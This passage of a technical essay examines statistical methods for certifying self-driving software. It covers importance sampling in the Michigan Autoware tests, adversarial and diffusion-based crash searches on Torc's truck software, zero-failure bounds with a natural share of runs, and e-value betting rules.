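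Liu and colleagues don't report the run's margin of error, the precision at which they stopped or the speed-up over plain simulation. Sun and colleagues say the method is generally 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The method can't have made Autoware's crashes that much more frequent per mile, because even one crash in every simulated mile would be only 332 times the natural rate. Testing Autoware didn't require much of a speed-up, because plain simulation would measure its crash rate to within 30% in about 14,000 miles. The method saves far more when the system is good and crashes are rare.

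The missing margin of error hardly matters for rejecting Autoware. If the estimate were ten times too high, the system would still crash about 100 times as often as human drivers. The margin of error would matter a great deal for a system whose estimated rate was close to the human one.

The result provides little evidence about learned driving policies. Autoware's neural networks are mainly in perception, the part that recognises objects in sensor data, and the testers bypassed perception by giving the software the true positions of everything around the car. So they mostly tested hand-written code that plans the car's path and speed. Feng and colleagues had applied the method to a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, but only in a highway simulation.

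Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla on the real track with version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software, which relies much more on learned networks. The Tesla passed all ten competency cases they ran, but they did not run the crash-rate test. Even if the ten cases had been independent draws from real traffic, passing them all would only give a 95% upper bound of 26% on the Tesla's failure probability.

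### Stopping at a relative width

Testers who estimate a crash rate often stop when the estimate is precise enough relative to its size, meaning that its relative half-width (half the width of the 95% interval divided by the estimate) falls below a chosen value. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses this measure. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) uses a similar measure to compare methods, and reports that its importance sampling needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling to reach a relative error of 10%.

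With plain sampling, reaching a relative half-width of r takes about (1.96/r)² crashes, whatever the crash rate. That is 43 crashes for a half-width of 30%, 96 for 20% and 384 for 10%. In the cut-in example, the testers would reach 30% after about 2,092 drives with importance sampling and 213,000 without it.

The rule can't end a test in which no crashes occur. It divides by the estimated crash rate, which is then zero, so the testers need a zero-failure bound instead.

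A more serious problem arises when the proposal neglects a kind of failure. Suppose the policy in the example also crashes on one ordinary drive in 5,000, perhaps because it sometimes misjudges a traffic light. Its true crash probability is then 0.0004, twice the estimate. The 2,092 test drives include about 1,883 ordinary ones, and the policy has a 69% chance of crashing on none of them. In that case, the testers stop and report 0.0002 with a margin of 30%, so the upper end of their interval is 0.00026.

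If the policy does crash on an ordinary drive, that crash has a weight of 1.11, as much as 111 crashes caused by cut-ins. The estimate jumps to about 0.0007 and the relative half-width to about 140%, so the testers keep testing. The rule therefore tends to end the test when, by chance, no crash of the neglected kind has occurred.

The crash rate on ordinary drives remains highly uncertain. After 1,883 of these drives without a crash, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper bound of 0.0016 on the crash probability per ordinary drive, eight times the testers' reported estimate. The stratified bound in the previous section uses the same reasoning.

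In the Michigan test, the proposal is most likely to undersample situations that people handle easily but the tested system doesn't. Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection because it predicted that a car on the cross street would drive through a red light. A surrogate based on human drivers would assign little danger to a car approaching a red light, so it wouldn't lead the simulator to make this situation more frequent. The testers noticed the fault because it occurred in traffic they hadn't altered to produce it, but they could easily miss a rarer fault of the same kind.

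### The third failure region

*Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) demonstrates the error in a problem small enough to check. A system has two random inputs and fails when their values lie in any of three separate regions. A threshold z sets how extreme the inputs must be to cause a failure, so failures become rarer as z increases.

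They estimate the failure probability with the improved cross-entropy method, which builds the proposal in stages. At each stage, it fits the proposal to all the samples from the previous stage, giving more weight to those in or near a failure region. The standard version uses light-tailed distributions, which rarely produce samples far from the previous ones. Their version mixes in a heavy-tailed distribution, especially in the early stages, to search more widely. They ran each version 50 times and compared the average estimate with the one from 100 million plain samples.

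| Threshold z | Standard version: spread between runs | Standard version: error of the average | Heavy-tailed version: spread between runs | Heavy-tailed version: error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 60.7% | 2.4% | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| 3.5 | 32.4% | 15.1% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| 4.0 | 18.3% | 22.6% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| 4.5 | 7.4% | 24.2% | 15.2% | 8.4% |

As failures became rarer, the runs of the standard version agreed more closely with one another but were further from the true value. At z = 3, some runs probably found the third region and others didn't, so the results were scattered. At z = 4.5, nearly all of them seem to have missed it and agreed on a value about 24% too low. The true value was more than four standard deviations above the average. A tester who repeated the procedure as a check would therefore have become more confident in the wrong answer.

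The standard version's error rose to 31% when its proposal was made more flexible, with six components instead of three. At z = 4.5, the heavy-tailed version had about a third of the standard version's error, although its results varied twice as much between runs. A tester who chose the more precise of the two would therefore have chosen the less accurate one.

Driving testers can protect themselves in a similar way by leaving some of the drives natural. If these make up 10% of the test, no weight can exceed 10, so a single unexpected crash is less likely to dominate the estimate. The natural drives also provide a zero-failure bound for the kinds of failure that the proposal undersamples. Importance sampling greatly reduces the number of drives needed to measure dangers that the surrogate captures, but bringing this bound down to 0.001 at 95% confidence still takes 2,995 natural drives, as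 many as testing without importance sampling.

*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* warns that such underestimates are extremely hard to detect. It mentions an existing method with a guarantee of correctness, but objects that the method gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, and only under certain conditions. Someone deciding whether to accept a vehicle may find an upper bound more useful than an estimate that could be too low without any sign of it.

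### How a policy's driving changes the dangers it meets

*Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) weights the crash probability in each scenario by how often the scenario occurs, as Zhao and colleagues do. Its method is designed for as few as five to twenty test scenarios, because importance sampling results vary too much with fewer than about 100 tests. The calculation uses the same scenario frequencies for every vehicle, but in traffic these frequencies depend partly on how the vehicle drives.

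Liu and colleagues give the example of a car that stays in another driver's blind spot, which makes that driver more likely to cut in on it. Suppose two policies each crash in 1% of dangerous cut-ins. One often drives in blind spots and meets a dangerous cut-in every 100 miles, while the other avoids them and meets one every 1,000 miles. The first crashes once in 10,000 miles and the second once in 100,000. A test that begins when the other car starts to cut in gives both policies the same score.

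The competency test begins at that moment. The cut-in scenario starts when the other car first moves sideways, and the pedestrian scenarios start when the pedestrian steps into the road. In these scenarios, the test ends once a collision is no longer possible, so it can also miss danger that the policy's reaction creates. Autoware passed every cut-in case in the revised test, though it overreacted in 81% of them. Sun and colleagues saw such a reaction lead to a crash in continuous traffic. After a car cut in, Autoware braked to a complete stop and then pulled away very slowly, and the car behind ran into it. The competency test has no car behind, so the same reaction would count as a pass.

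The error can also go the other way. A policy that keeps a large distance from other cars avoids many of the hardest cases in traffic, but the competency test may put it in those cases anyway.

Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public data set of recorded traffic to find out which gaps and speeds are typical. A tester could weight the scenarios by how often they occur in that data, but the result would apply only to a policy that met cut-ins as often as the recorded vehicles did, and at the same gaps and speeds.

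The driving intelligence test simulates whole laps, so it includes how the policy's speed, lane and distance from other cars determine which dangers can arise. The weights correct only for the other drivers' choices in the resulting situations. However, the simulated drivers treat the tested car like any other. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* notes that people may drive differently around an automated vehicle, in which case even natural traffic depends on the system under test.

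The testers lost some of this advantage by leaving out laps on which the car got stuck. In one case, another car edged in at a roundabout, and Autoware replanned its path and then couldn't move. A car that stops in a roundabout endangers the traffic behind it, and the crash rate should include any collisions that result.

Retraining can also change which dangers a policy encounters. If a new version follows other cars more closely or drives more often in a different lane, its crash rate may rise even though it reacts to each danger as before. Rerunning the old scenarios from the moment of danger would not reveal this, so the testers have to simulate whole laps again for each version.

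## Searching for crashes in a truck simulator, and a rule that allows for the search

The Michigan testers decide before the test how the simulator will make danger more common, whereas a search algorithm uses the results so far to choose the next scenario. This adaptive selection can find crashes much faster than random testing, but the tests no longer all have the same chance of failure, so (1 − p)^n no longer applies.

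*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) describes such a search. Researchers from Stanford University and Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, tested Torc's driving software in a simulator. A car cuts in front of the truck on a highway, and the simulator adds errors to the truck's perception of the car's position. The researchers compared random errors with errors chosen by two search methods.

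| How the errors were chosen | Runs | Runs with a crash | Average log-probability of the errors in crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,000 | None | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | About 3% | −1,491 |

The software generates possible paths, chooses among them by a hierarchy of rules, and refines the choice with quadratic programming, a standard optimisation method. It is much better than the simple car-following formula that researchers often use in such studies, which crashed in 40% of random runs. The software is not an end-to-end learned policy, but both search methods treat it as a black box, so testers could also apply them to a learned policy.

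### How the two searches work

Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary by reinforcement learning. At each moment, the adversary chooses an error to add to the car's perceived position, and its reward is the log-probability of that error, so less likely errors earn less reward. If the run ends without a crash, the adversary also receives a large fixed penalty, plus another that grows with the smallest distance between the truck and the car. It should therefore learn to cause crashes with the most likely errors it can find.

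The method comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The near-collisions the method found contributed to the system's certification case. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and introduced deep reinforcement learning, which found likelier failures than the earlier search algorithm.

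Diffusion-based failure sampling aims for a varied collection of failures. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, introduced the method, which repeats four steps:

1. Generate a batch of error sequences, at first purely at random.
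2. Simulate each one and record how close the system came to failing.
3. Set a new, stricter threshold that only the most dangerous part of the batch meets.
4. Retrain the model on dangerous sequences, and ask it for sequences that come closer still.

For the truck, closeness to failure was the smallest distance to the other car, and the threshold kept the most dangerous 30% of each batch.

The two methods found different crashes. The adversary suffered from mode collapse, repeatedly producing variations on a single pattern. Its errors still caused a crash in all 200 further runs in which Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in distance by five metres either way. The diffusion model crashed the truck much less often, but its errors were more varied and much more probable. The average log-probabilities differ by about 1,380, which corresponds to a factor of roughly 10^599, although differences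 in run length may account for some of the gap.

Nine of the diffusion model's 300 runs ended in a crash. Warner and colleagues class four as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. On average, however, the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, about two seconds after the time to collision had fallen below 1.5 seconds. A truck that reacted sooner might have avoided some of these four crashes.

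### What the crash counts support

Only the random runs can be used to bound the crash probability. By the zero-failure formula, 2,000 runs without a crash give a 95% upper bound of 0.0015. These runs took about 26 hours. A bound of 0.001 at 99% confidence needs 4,603 crash-free runs, which would take two and a half days at the same speed and cost about $72 at the computing price that Warner and colleagues quote.

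The bound applies only to this scenario and to the assumed sensor errors. Warner and colleagues drew the errors from a normal distribution instead of measuring real ones. The distribution's spread grows with distance, reaching about two metres lengthwise for a car 50 metres ahead. They treat this as the worst performance that still meets the sensor's specification, so a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe.

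That argument limits the size of the errors but not how long they last. Warner and colleagues score a sequence by adding up the log-probabilities of its steps, which treats successive errors as independent. Independent errors largely cancel out over a few seconds. But a badly aligned sensor could place the car slightly too far to the left for the whole manoeuvre, and the adversary needed a leftward bias to cause a crash. The sensor's errors could stay within the assumed spread at every moment and still make the car crash more often than the bound allows. The experiment also doesn't show how well the simulator matches a real truck.

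The other two percentages measure how well the searches find crashes. With the same truck in the same scenario, the adversary's crash rate ranged from 3% to 100% across the settings Warner and colleagues tried. Changing the learning rate alone moved it from 3% to 96%.

Delecki and colleagues show how much a search rate can differ from a failure rate. They estimated the true failure probabilities of several simulated systems by brute force. For a lunar lander, this took two billion random runs, the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. They then trained three search methods on each system and drew 1,000 samples from each. The third was a version of the cross-entropy method, which the previous section described.

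| System | True failure probability | Diffusion model | Adaptive stress testing | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.00000056 | 67% | 91% | 0% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 0.00011 | 69% | 41% | 42% |

For the lander, two of the search methods produced failures more than a million times as often as random testing would, and the third, the cross-entropy method, found none. A tester who relied on the cross-entropy method and stopped when it found no failures would have concluded that the lander never misses its pad. Adaptive stress testing had the highest failure rate but represented the true failures poorly, since only 3% of them had one of its samples nearby, compared with 88% for the diffusion model.

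The log-probabilities don't give a failure rate either. Warner and colleagues describe the diffusion model's crashes as about as likely as ordinary random runs, but this compares individual error sequences, so crashes could still be rare. A hundred heads in a row is exactly as probable as any other particular sequence of a hundred coin tosses, but it almost never happens because nearly all the possible sequences mix heads and tails. To estimate the crash probability, testers would need to know how many crash sequences there are as well as how probable each one is.

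The search does show that crashes are possible under the assumed errors, which the random runs could not show, and the developers can now study those crashes. Warner and colleagues grouped the adversary's crashes into three patterns and found that lengthwise errors mattered more than sideways ones. The averaged pattern from each group caused crashes again in every scenario they tried.

### A floor under the search

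Testers can search for crashes and bound the failure rate in the same test if they draw some of the scenarios from the operational profile. Before each run, a computer draws the scenario from that profile with probability e, and otherwise the search algorithm chooses it. The algorithm may use everything that has happened so far, and the testers may replace it partway through the test.

Suppose the system's true failure probability is p. Whatever the search does, the next run has a chance of at least e that its scenario comes from the profile, and such a scenario causes a failure with probability p. The chance that the next run fails is therefore at least ep after any history. The chance of a pass is at most 1 − ep, and multiplying over n runs gives

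chance of n passes ≤ (1 − ep)^n.

The runs don't have to be independent of one another, because the limit on each factor holds whatever came before. The required number of passes follows as in the ordinary zero-failure bound, with ep in place of p:

n = ln α / ln(1 − ep).

| Natural share e | Passes needed for p below 0.001, 99% confidence | Natural runs among them, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,603 | 4,603 |
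| 0.5 | 9,209 | 4,605 |
| 0.2 | 23,024 | 4,605 |
| 0.1 | 46,050 | 4,605 |
| 0 | No number is enough | 0 |

When the test plan is fixed in advance, this correction is the one Bishop and Povyakalo derived for a wrong operational profile, with 1/e as the largest possible ratio of a scenario's share of use to its share of the tests. Here the plan may also change after every run.

The last column shows that the guarantee comes entirely from the natural runs. If the computer records which runs were natural, testers can wait for 4,603 natural passes and ignore the rest. The searched runs are useful for finding faults, but their passes don't shorten the test.

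The random choice has to be made once for the whole run. The adversary in the truck experiment picks a new error at every moment. If each error had a 90% chance of being natural, the chance that all of them were natural over 100 moments would be 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. With that as the only guaranteed value of e, the test would need more than 170 million passes.

### Why no search is better in the worst case

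The earlier conclusion about fixed test plans also holds for searches that adapt. Testers without other evidence can't do better than follow the operational profile, even though it may seem wasteful that 18,000 deliberately dangerous runs don't count.

Suppose traffic consists of ten million equally probable scenarios, and the policy fails in 10,000 of them, scattered completely at random. Its failure probability is then 0.001. However a tester chooses the next new scenario, the policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in it, because earlier passes show only that those particular scenarios are safe. After n different scenarios, the chance of having seen no failure is almost exactly 0.999^n. A tester who repeats scenarios is less likely to find a failure in the same number of tests.

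This is an average over all the ways of scattering the failures, so no search can beat it in every arrangement, and a search that beats it in some must do worse in others. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) contains a related result for estimates of rare probabilities. Changing the sampling distribution can improve on plain random sampling only if the probability it gives the failures isn't negligible compared with their true probability.

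Real failures cluster, often in situations that an engineer would call dangerous, which is why searches work. Testers would need 459 passes instead of the 4,603 if they could show that their search was at least ten times as likely as ordinary traffic to trigger any fault the policy might have, including faults that nobody has found yet.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, reach a similar conclusion about tests of AI systems, where engineers often choose 10 to 50 cases as they go along. They write that such tests can't measure average performance, and instead ask whether the system performs below a threshold on any sufficiently large group of cases, and whether a particular auditor would eventually find such a group. If the auditor doesn't find one, the system has passed that auditor's test. Passing rules out such a group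 only if the auditor is good enough to find any that exists.

In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, auditors that followed a fixed plan often passed systems with a real weakness. Adaptive auditors needed many more cases to pass a sound system, which Zhou and colleagues consider desirable because a pass from a good auditor should be hard to obtain. They also prove that an auditor with a fixed budget can't usefully declare a pass before using all of it.

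In one of their examples, a language model extracted social information from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the chosen threshold of 83%, but it failed the audit because it agreed only 58% of the time in its worst category. The groups in these audits made up at least 5% of cases, and a fault that affects one case in 1,000 is much harder to find.

### Screening scenarios before running them

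The searched runs need much less computation if scenarios are quick to draw and slow to simulate. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) studies the same problem for data that experts have to label. Items arrive in their natural proportions, and an algorithm sets the probability of requesting each label. It can base that probability on everything it has learned, but can never set it below a fixed minimum.

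In a driving test, the testers draw 23,024 scenarios from the operational profile. A quick check, perhaps with a crude model of the vehicle, marks 1% of them as dangerous. The testers run all of those and a random fifth of the rest. Every scenario then has at least a 20% chance of being run, so the formula with e = 0.2 applies. If no run fails, the testers can again conclude with 99% confidence that p is below 0.001.

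This takes 4,789 runs on average, only 4% more than the ordinary test, but includes about 230 dangerous scenarios instead of 46. Suppose a fault causes a failure once in 10,000 scenarios, always in one that the check would mark. The ordinary test misses it 63% of the time and the screened test 10%. If the check is useless, the testers have done an average of 186 extra runs, and the guarantee still holds.

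### Betting against a bad system

The rules so far end at the first failure. To continue after one without fixing the number of extensions in advance, testers can use e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. (The name is unrelated to the share e above.)

*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) describes how testers can accumulate evidence by computing an e-value from each new result and multiplying it into a running product. If the hypothesis is true, the product has no tendency to grow, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The testers can therefore check the product after every run and reject the hypothesis as soon as it reaches 100, with at most a 1% chance of rejecting a true hypothesis.

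The money in Chen and Weng's betting method, which appeared earlier in connection with simulators, behaves in the same way. Here the tester starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that p is at least 0.001. For runs drawn from the operational profile, each result multiplies the money by

1 + λ(0.001 − F),

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and λ is the stake. If p is 0.001, the average of F is also 0.001, so the bet is fair. If p is higher, the tester loses on average. The tester may change the stake between runs but must fix it before seeing the next result.

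This kind of bet comes from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). Xu and colleagues cite a proof that, for averages of bounded quantities, every such test that cannot be improved on is a bet of this form.

The money must not become negative, so the stake can be at most 1/0.999. At that maximum, the bet reproduces the zero-failure rule, and the money reaches 100 after 4,603 passes. A single failure reduces the money to zero, and the tester can't recover. With a smaller stake, the tester keeps some money after a failure, but the money grows more slowly.

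| Stake, as a share of the largest | Runs needed without a failure | Runs needed with one failure | Runs needed with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,603 | Never passes | Never passes |
| 90% | 5,115 | 7,673 | 10,231 |
| 50% | 9,204 | 10,590 | 11,976 |

At half the largest stake, each failure halves the money, and it takes about 1,386 passes to earn back the loss. A system that fails less than once per 1,386 passes or so is certain to pass the test eventually. At 90% of the largest stake, it takes about 2,557 passes to earn back the loss from each failure, but very reliable systems need fewer runs to pass the test. A system with a tenth of the target failure rate needs about 6,900 runs on average at 90%, compared with about 10,700 at 50%.

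The half stake is equivalent to Wald's sequential test of a system at the target against one twice as reliable, without the boundary for rejecting the system. Unlike a fixed plan, it doesn't require testers to say beforehand how long they are willing to continue. The planned extension for the reactor needed 5,296 runs without a failure or 6,963 with one, but testing could not validly continue after a second failure. Brannath and Fischer describe the same trade-off in clinical trials, where planned designs are built to use the whole permitted error, while e-values let researchers continue.

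As with Wald's test, the tester can continue after a failure only if the system stays the same. The smaller stakes are therefore most useful when failures don't lead to a repair, for example because minor rule violations count as failures and the target allows for them.

### Failures that the search finds

Failures in searched runs need importance weights, as in the Michigan test, so the bet replaces F with wF, where w is the scenario's weight. The natural runs again cap the weights, here at 1/e. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) credits this device, called a defensive mixture, to the statistician Hesterberg. It warns that without one, a learned proposal can fit the failures well and still produce estimates with infinite variance.

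At e = 0.2, the largest weight is 5, and the stake can be at most 1/(5 − 0.001). With that stake, a clean record needs 23,024 runs, as before. The effect of a failure now depends on where it happens:

- If the search makes a scenario 100 times as common as in traffic, a failure there has a weight of 0.01. It costs the tester about nine further passes.
- If the search never chooses a scenario, it can appear only through the natural runs. A failure there has a weight of 5 and takes all the money.

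The adversary's many crashes in the truck experiment would probably have tiny weights and hardly affect the bet, because its errors are improbable in ordinary use. A single crash under ordinary errors would affect the bet far more.

To calculate the weights, testers need to know how likely the search was to produce each failing scenario, which can be difficult for a diffusion model. If they can't work it out, they can bet only on the natural runs, which have a weight of 1.

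*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows that weighted results can remain valid even when an algorithm keeps changing how it collects the data. The algorithm must give every choice that matters some chance of being picked, so this guarantee doesn't cover a search that always runs the scenario that looks most dangerous.

They prefer methods that don't depend on the largest possible weight. In their example, a trial gives most patients a new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group gets it with probability 1/1,000. Most of the weights are then 5, but the largest is 1,000, and an interval based on the largest would be needlessly wide. In a crash test, however, the policy may fail in the rare group with the large weight. A tester who has seen no failures can't rule that out from the observed weights, so the simple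 rule here uses the largest possible weight.

### Two certification methods from 2026

One recent method for certifying control systems is based on bounded weights, and another on e-values. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights. It starts with a set of initial states from which a simplified model predicts that the system will meet its requirements. The aim is to find out how often the system fails from those states in a more detailed simulation.

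Their algorithm first explores the set and learns a region where failures seem likely. It then draws fresh samples from a mixture of that region and the natural distribution. Dietrich and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)),

where Z̄ is the average weighted failure, V is the variance of the weighted results, N is the number of samples and W is the largest possible weight.

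In their first test, a car must brake to avoid hitting the car in front. The simplified model assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car braked at only 3 and crashed from 0.85% of the starting states. The new bound approached that percentage faster than the standard bound based on plain random sampling. Dietrich and colleagues observed that the gap shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N. This faster rate can't continue indefinitely, because a mixture always contains some passes and the variance never reaches zero.

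In the second test, a small four-rotor aircraft had to stay within a range of heights. Its true failure probability was about 1.37%. After a million samples, the new method gave an upper bound of 1.38% and the standard method gave 1.43%, both with 99.9999% confidence. The learned region missed some failures, but the bound remained valid because the natural part of the mixture still covered them.

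Both systems fail far more often than once in 1,000 runs. The method is less suited to records without failures, because the first two terms of the bound are then zero but the third remains. For a target of 0.001 at 99% confidence and a natural share of 0.2, it requires about 61,800 samples without a failure, compared with 23,024 under the rule above. Its advantage is that it gives a valid bound for any number of failures. The proof assumes independent samples from one fixed mixture with known probabilities, so the search has to finish before the certification starts.

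Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, drop the assumption of independence. They consider a robot that keeps an extra margin from obstacles because its model of its own movement is imperfect. A large margin keeps the robot safe but slows it down. The robot starts with a margin known to be safe and tests smaller ones as it drives, by betting against the hypothesis that the model's error exceeds the margin too often.

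In their introductory example, "too often" means at least 10% of the time. With a stake of one half, the robot needs 62 steps without an exceedance to reach 95% confidence, whereas it would need 29 with the largest stake. In the full method, the robot splits its money among several stakes so that its success doesn't depend on choosing the right one.

They prove that, with a chosen probability, every margin the robot certifies had an acceptable risk at some time before its certification. This holds even if the steps depend on one another and the risk changes, but the guarantee doesn't extend to the present. In an example with simulated share prices, the method correctly certified a loss limit on day 725, and the risk of exceeding that limit later rose above the permitted level again.

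The robot can therefore use a certificate for the next step only if there is a known limit on how much the risk can have risen since the test. Trakas and colleagues derive this limit from the robot's dynamics, the shapes of the obstacles and an assumed bound on how quickly the disturbances can change. They also assume that the starting margin always works.

They tested four versions of the method with five settings each, running 200 simulated trips through a maze for each combination. The risk did not exceed the limit on any trip. With two existing adaptive methods, which control only the average risk over time, it exceeded the limit on 99.5% and 65.5% of trips. The best version shortened the average trip from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. The permitted risk was 30% per step, and exceeding the margin does not necessarily mean a collision, so these results are far from showing that the method can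 meet a crash target of 0.001.
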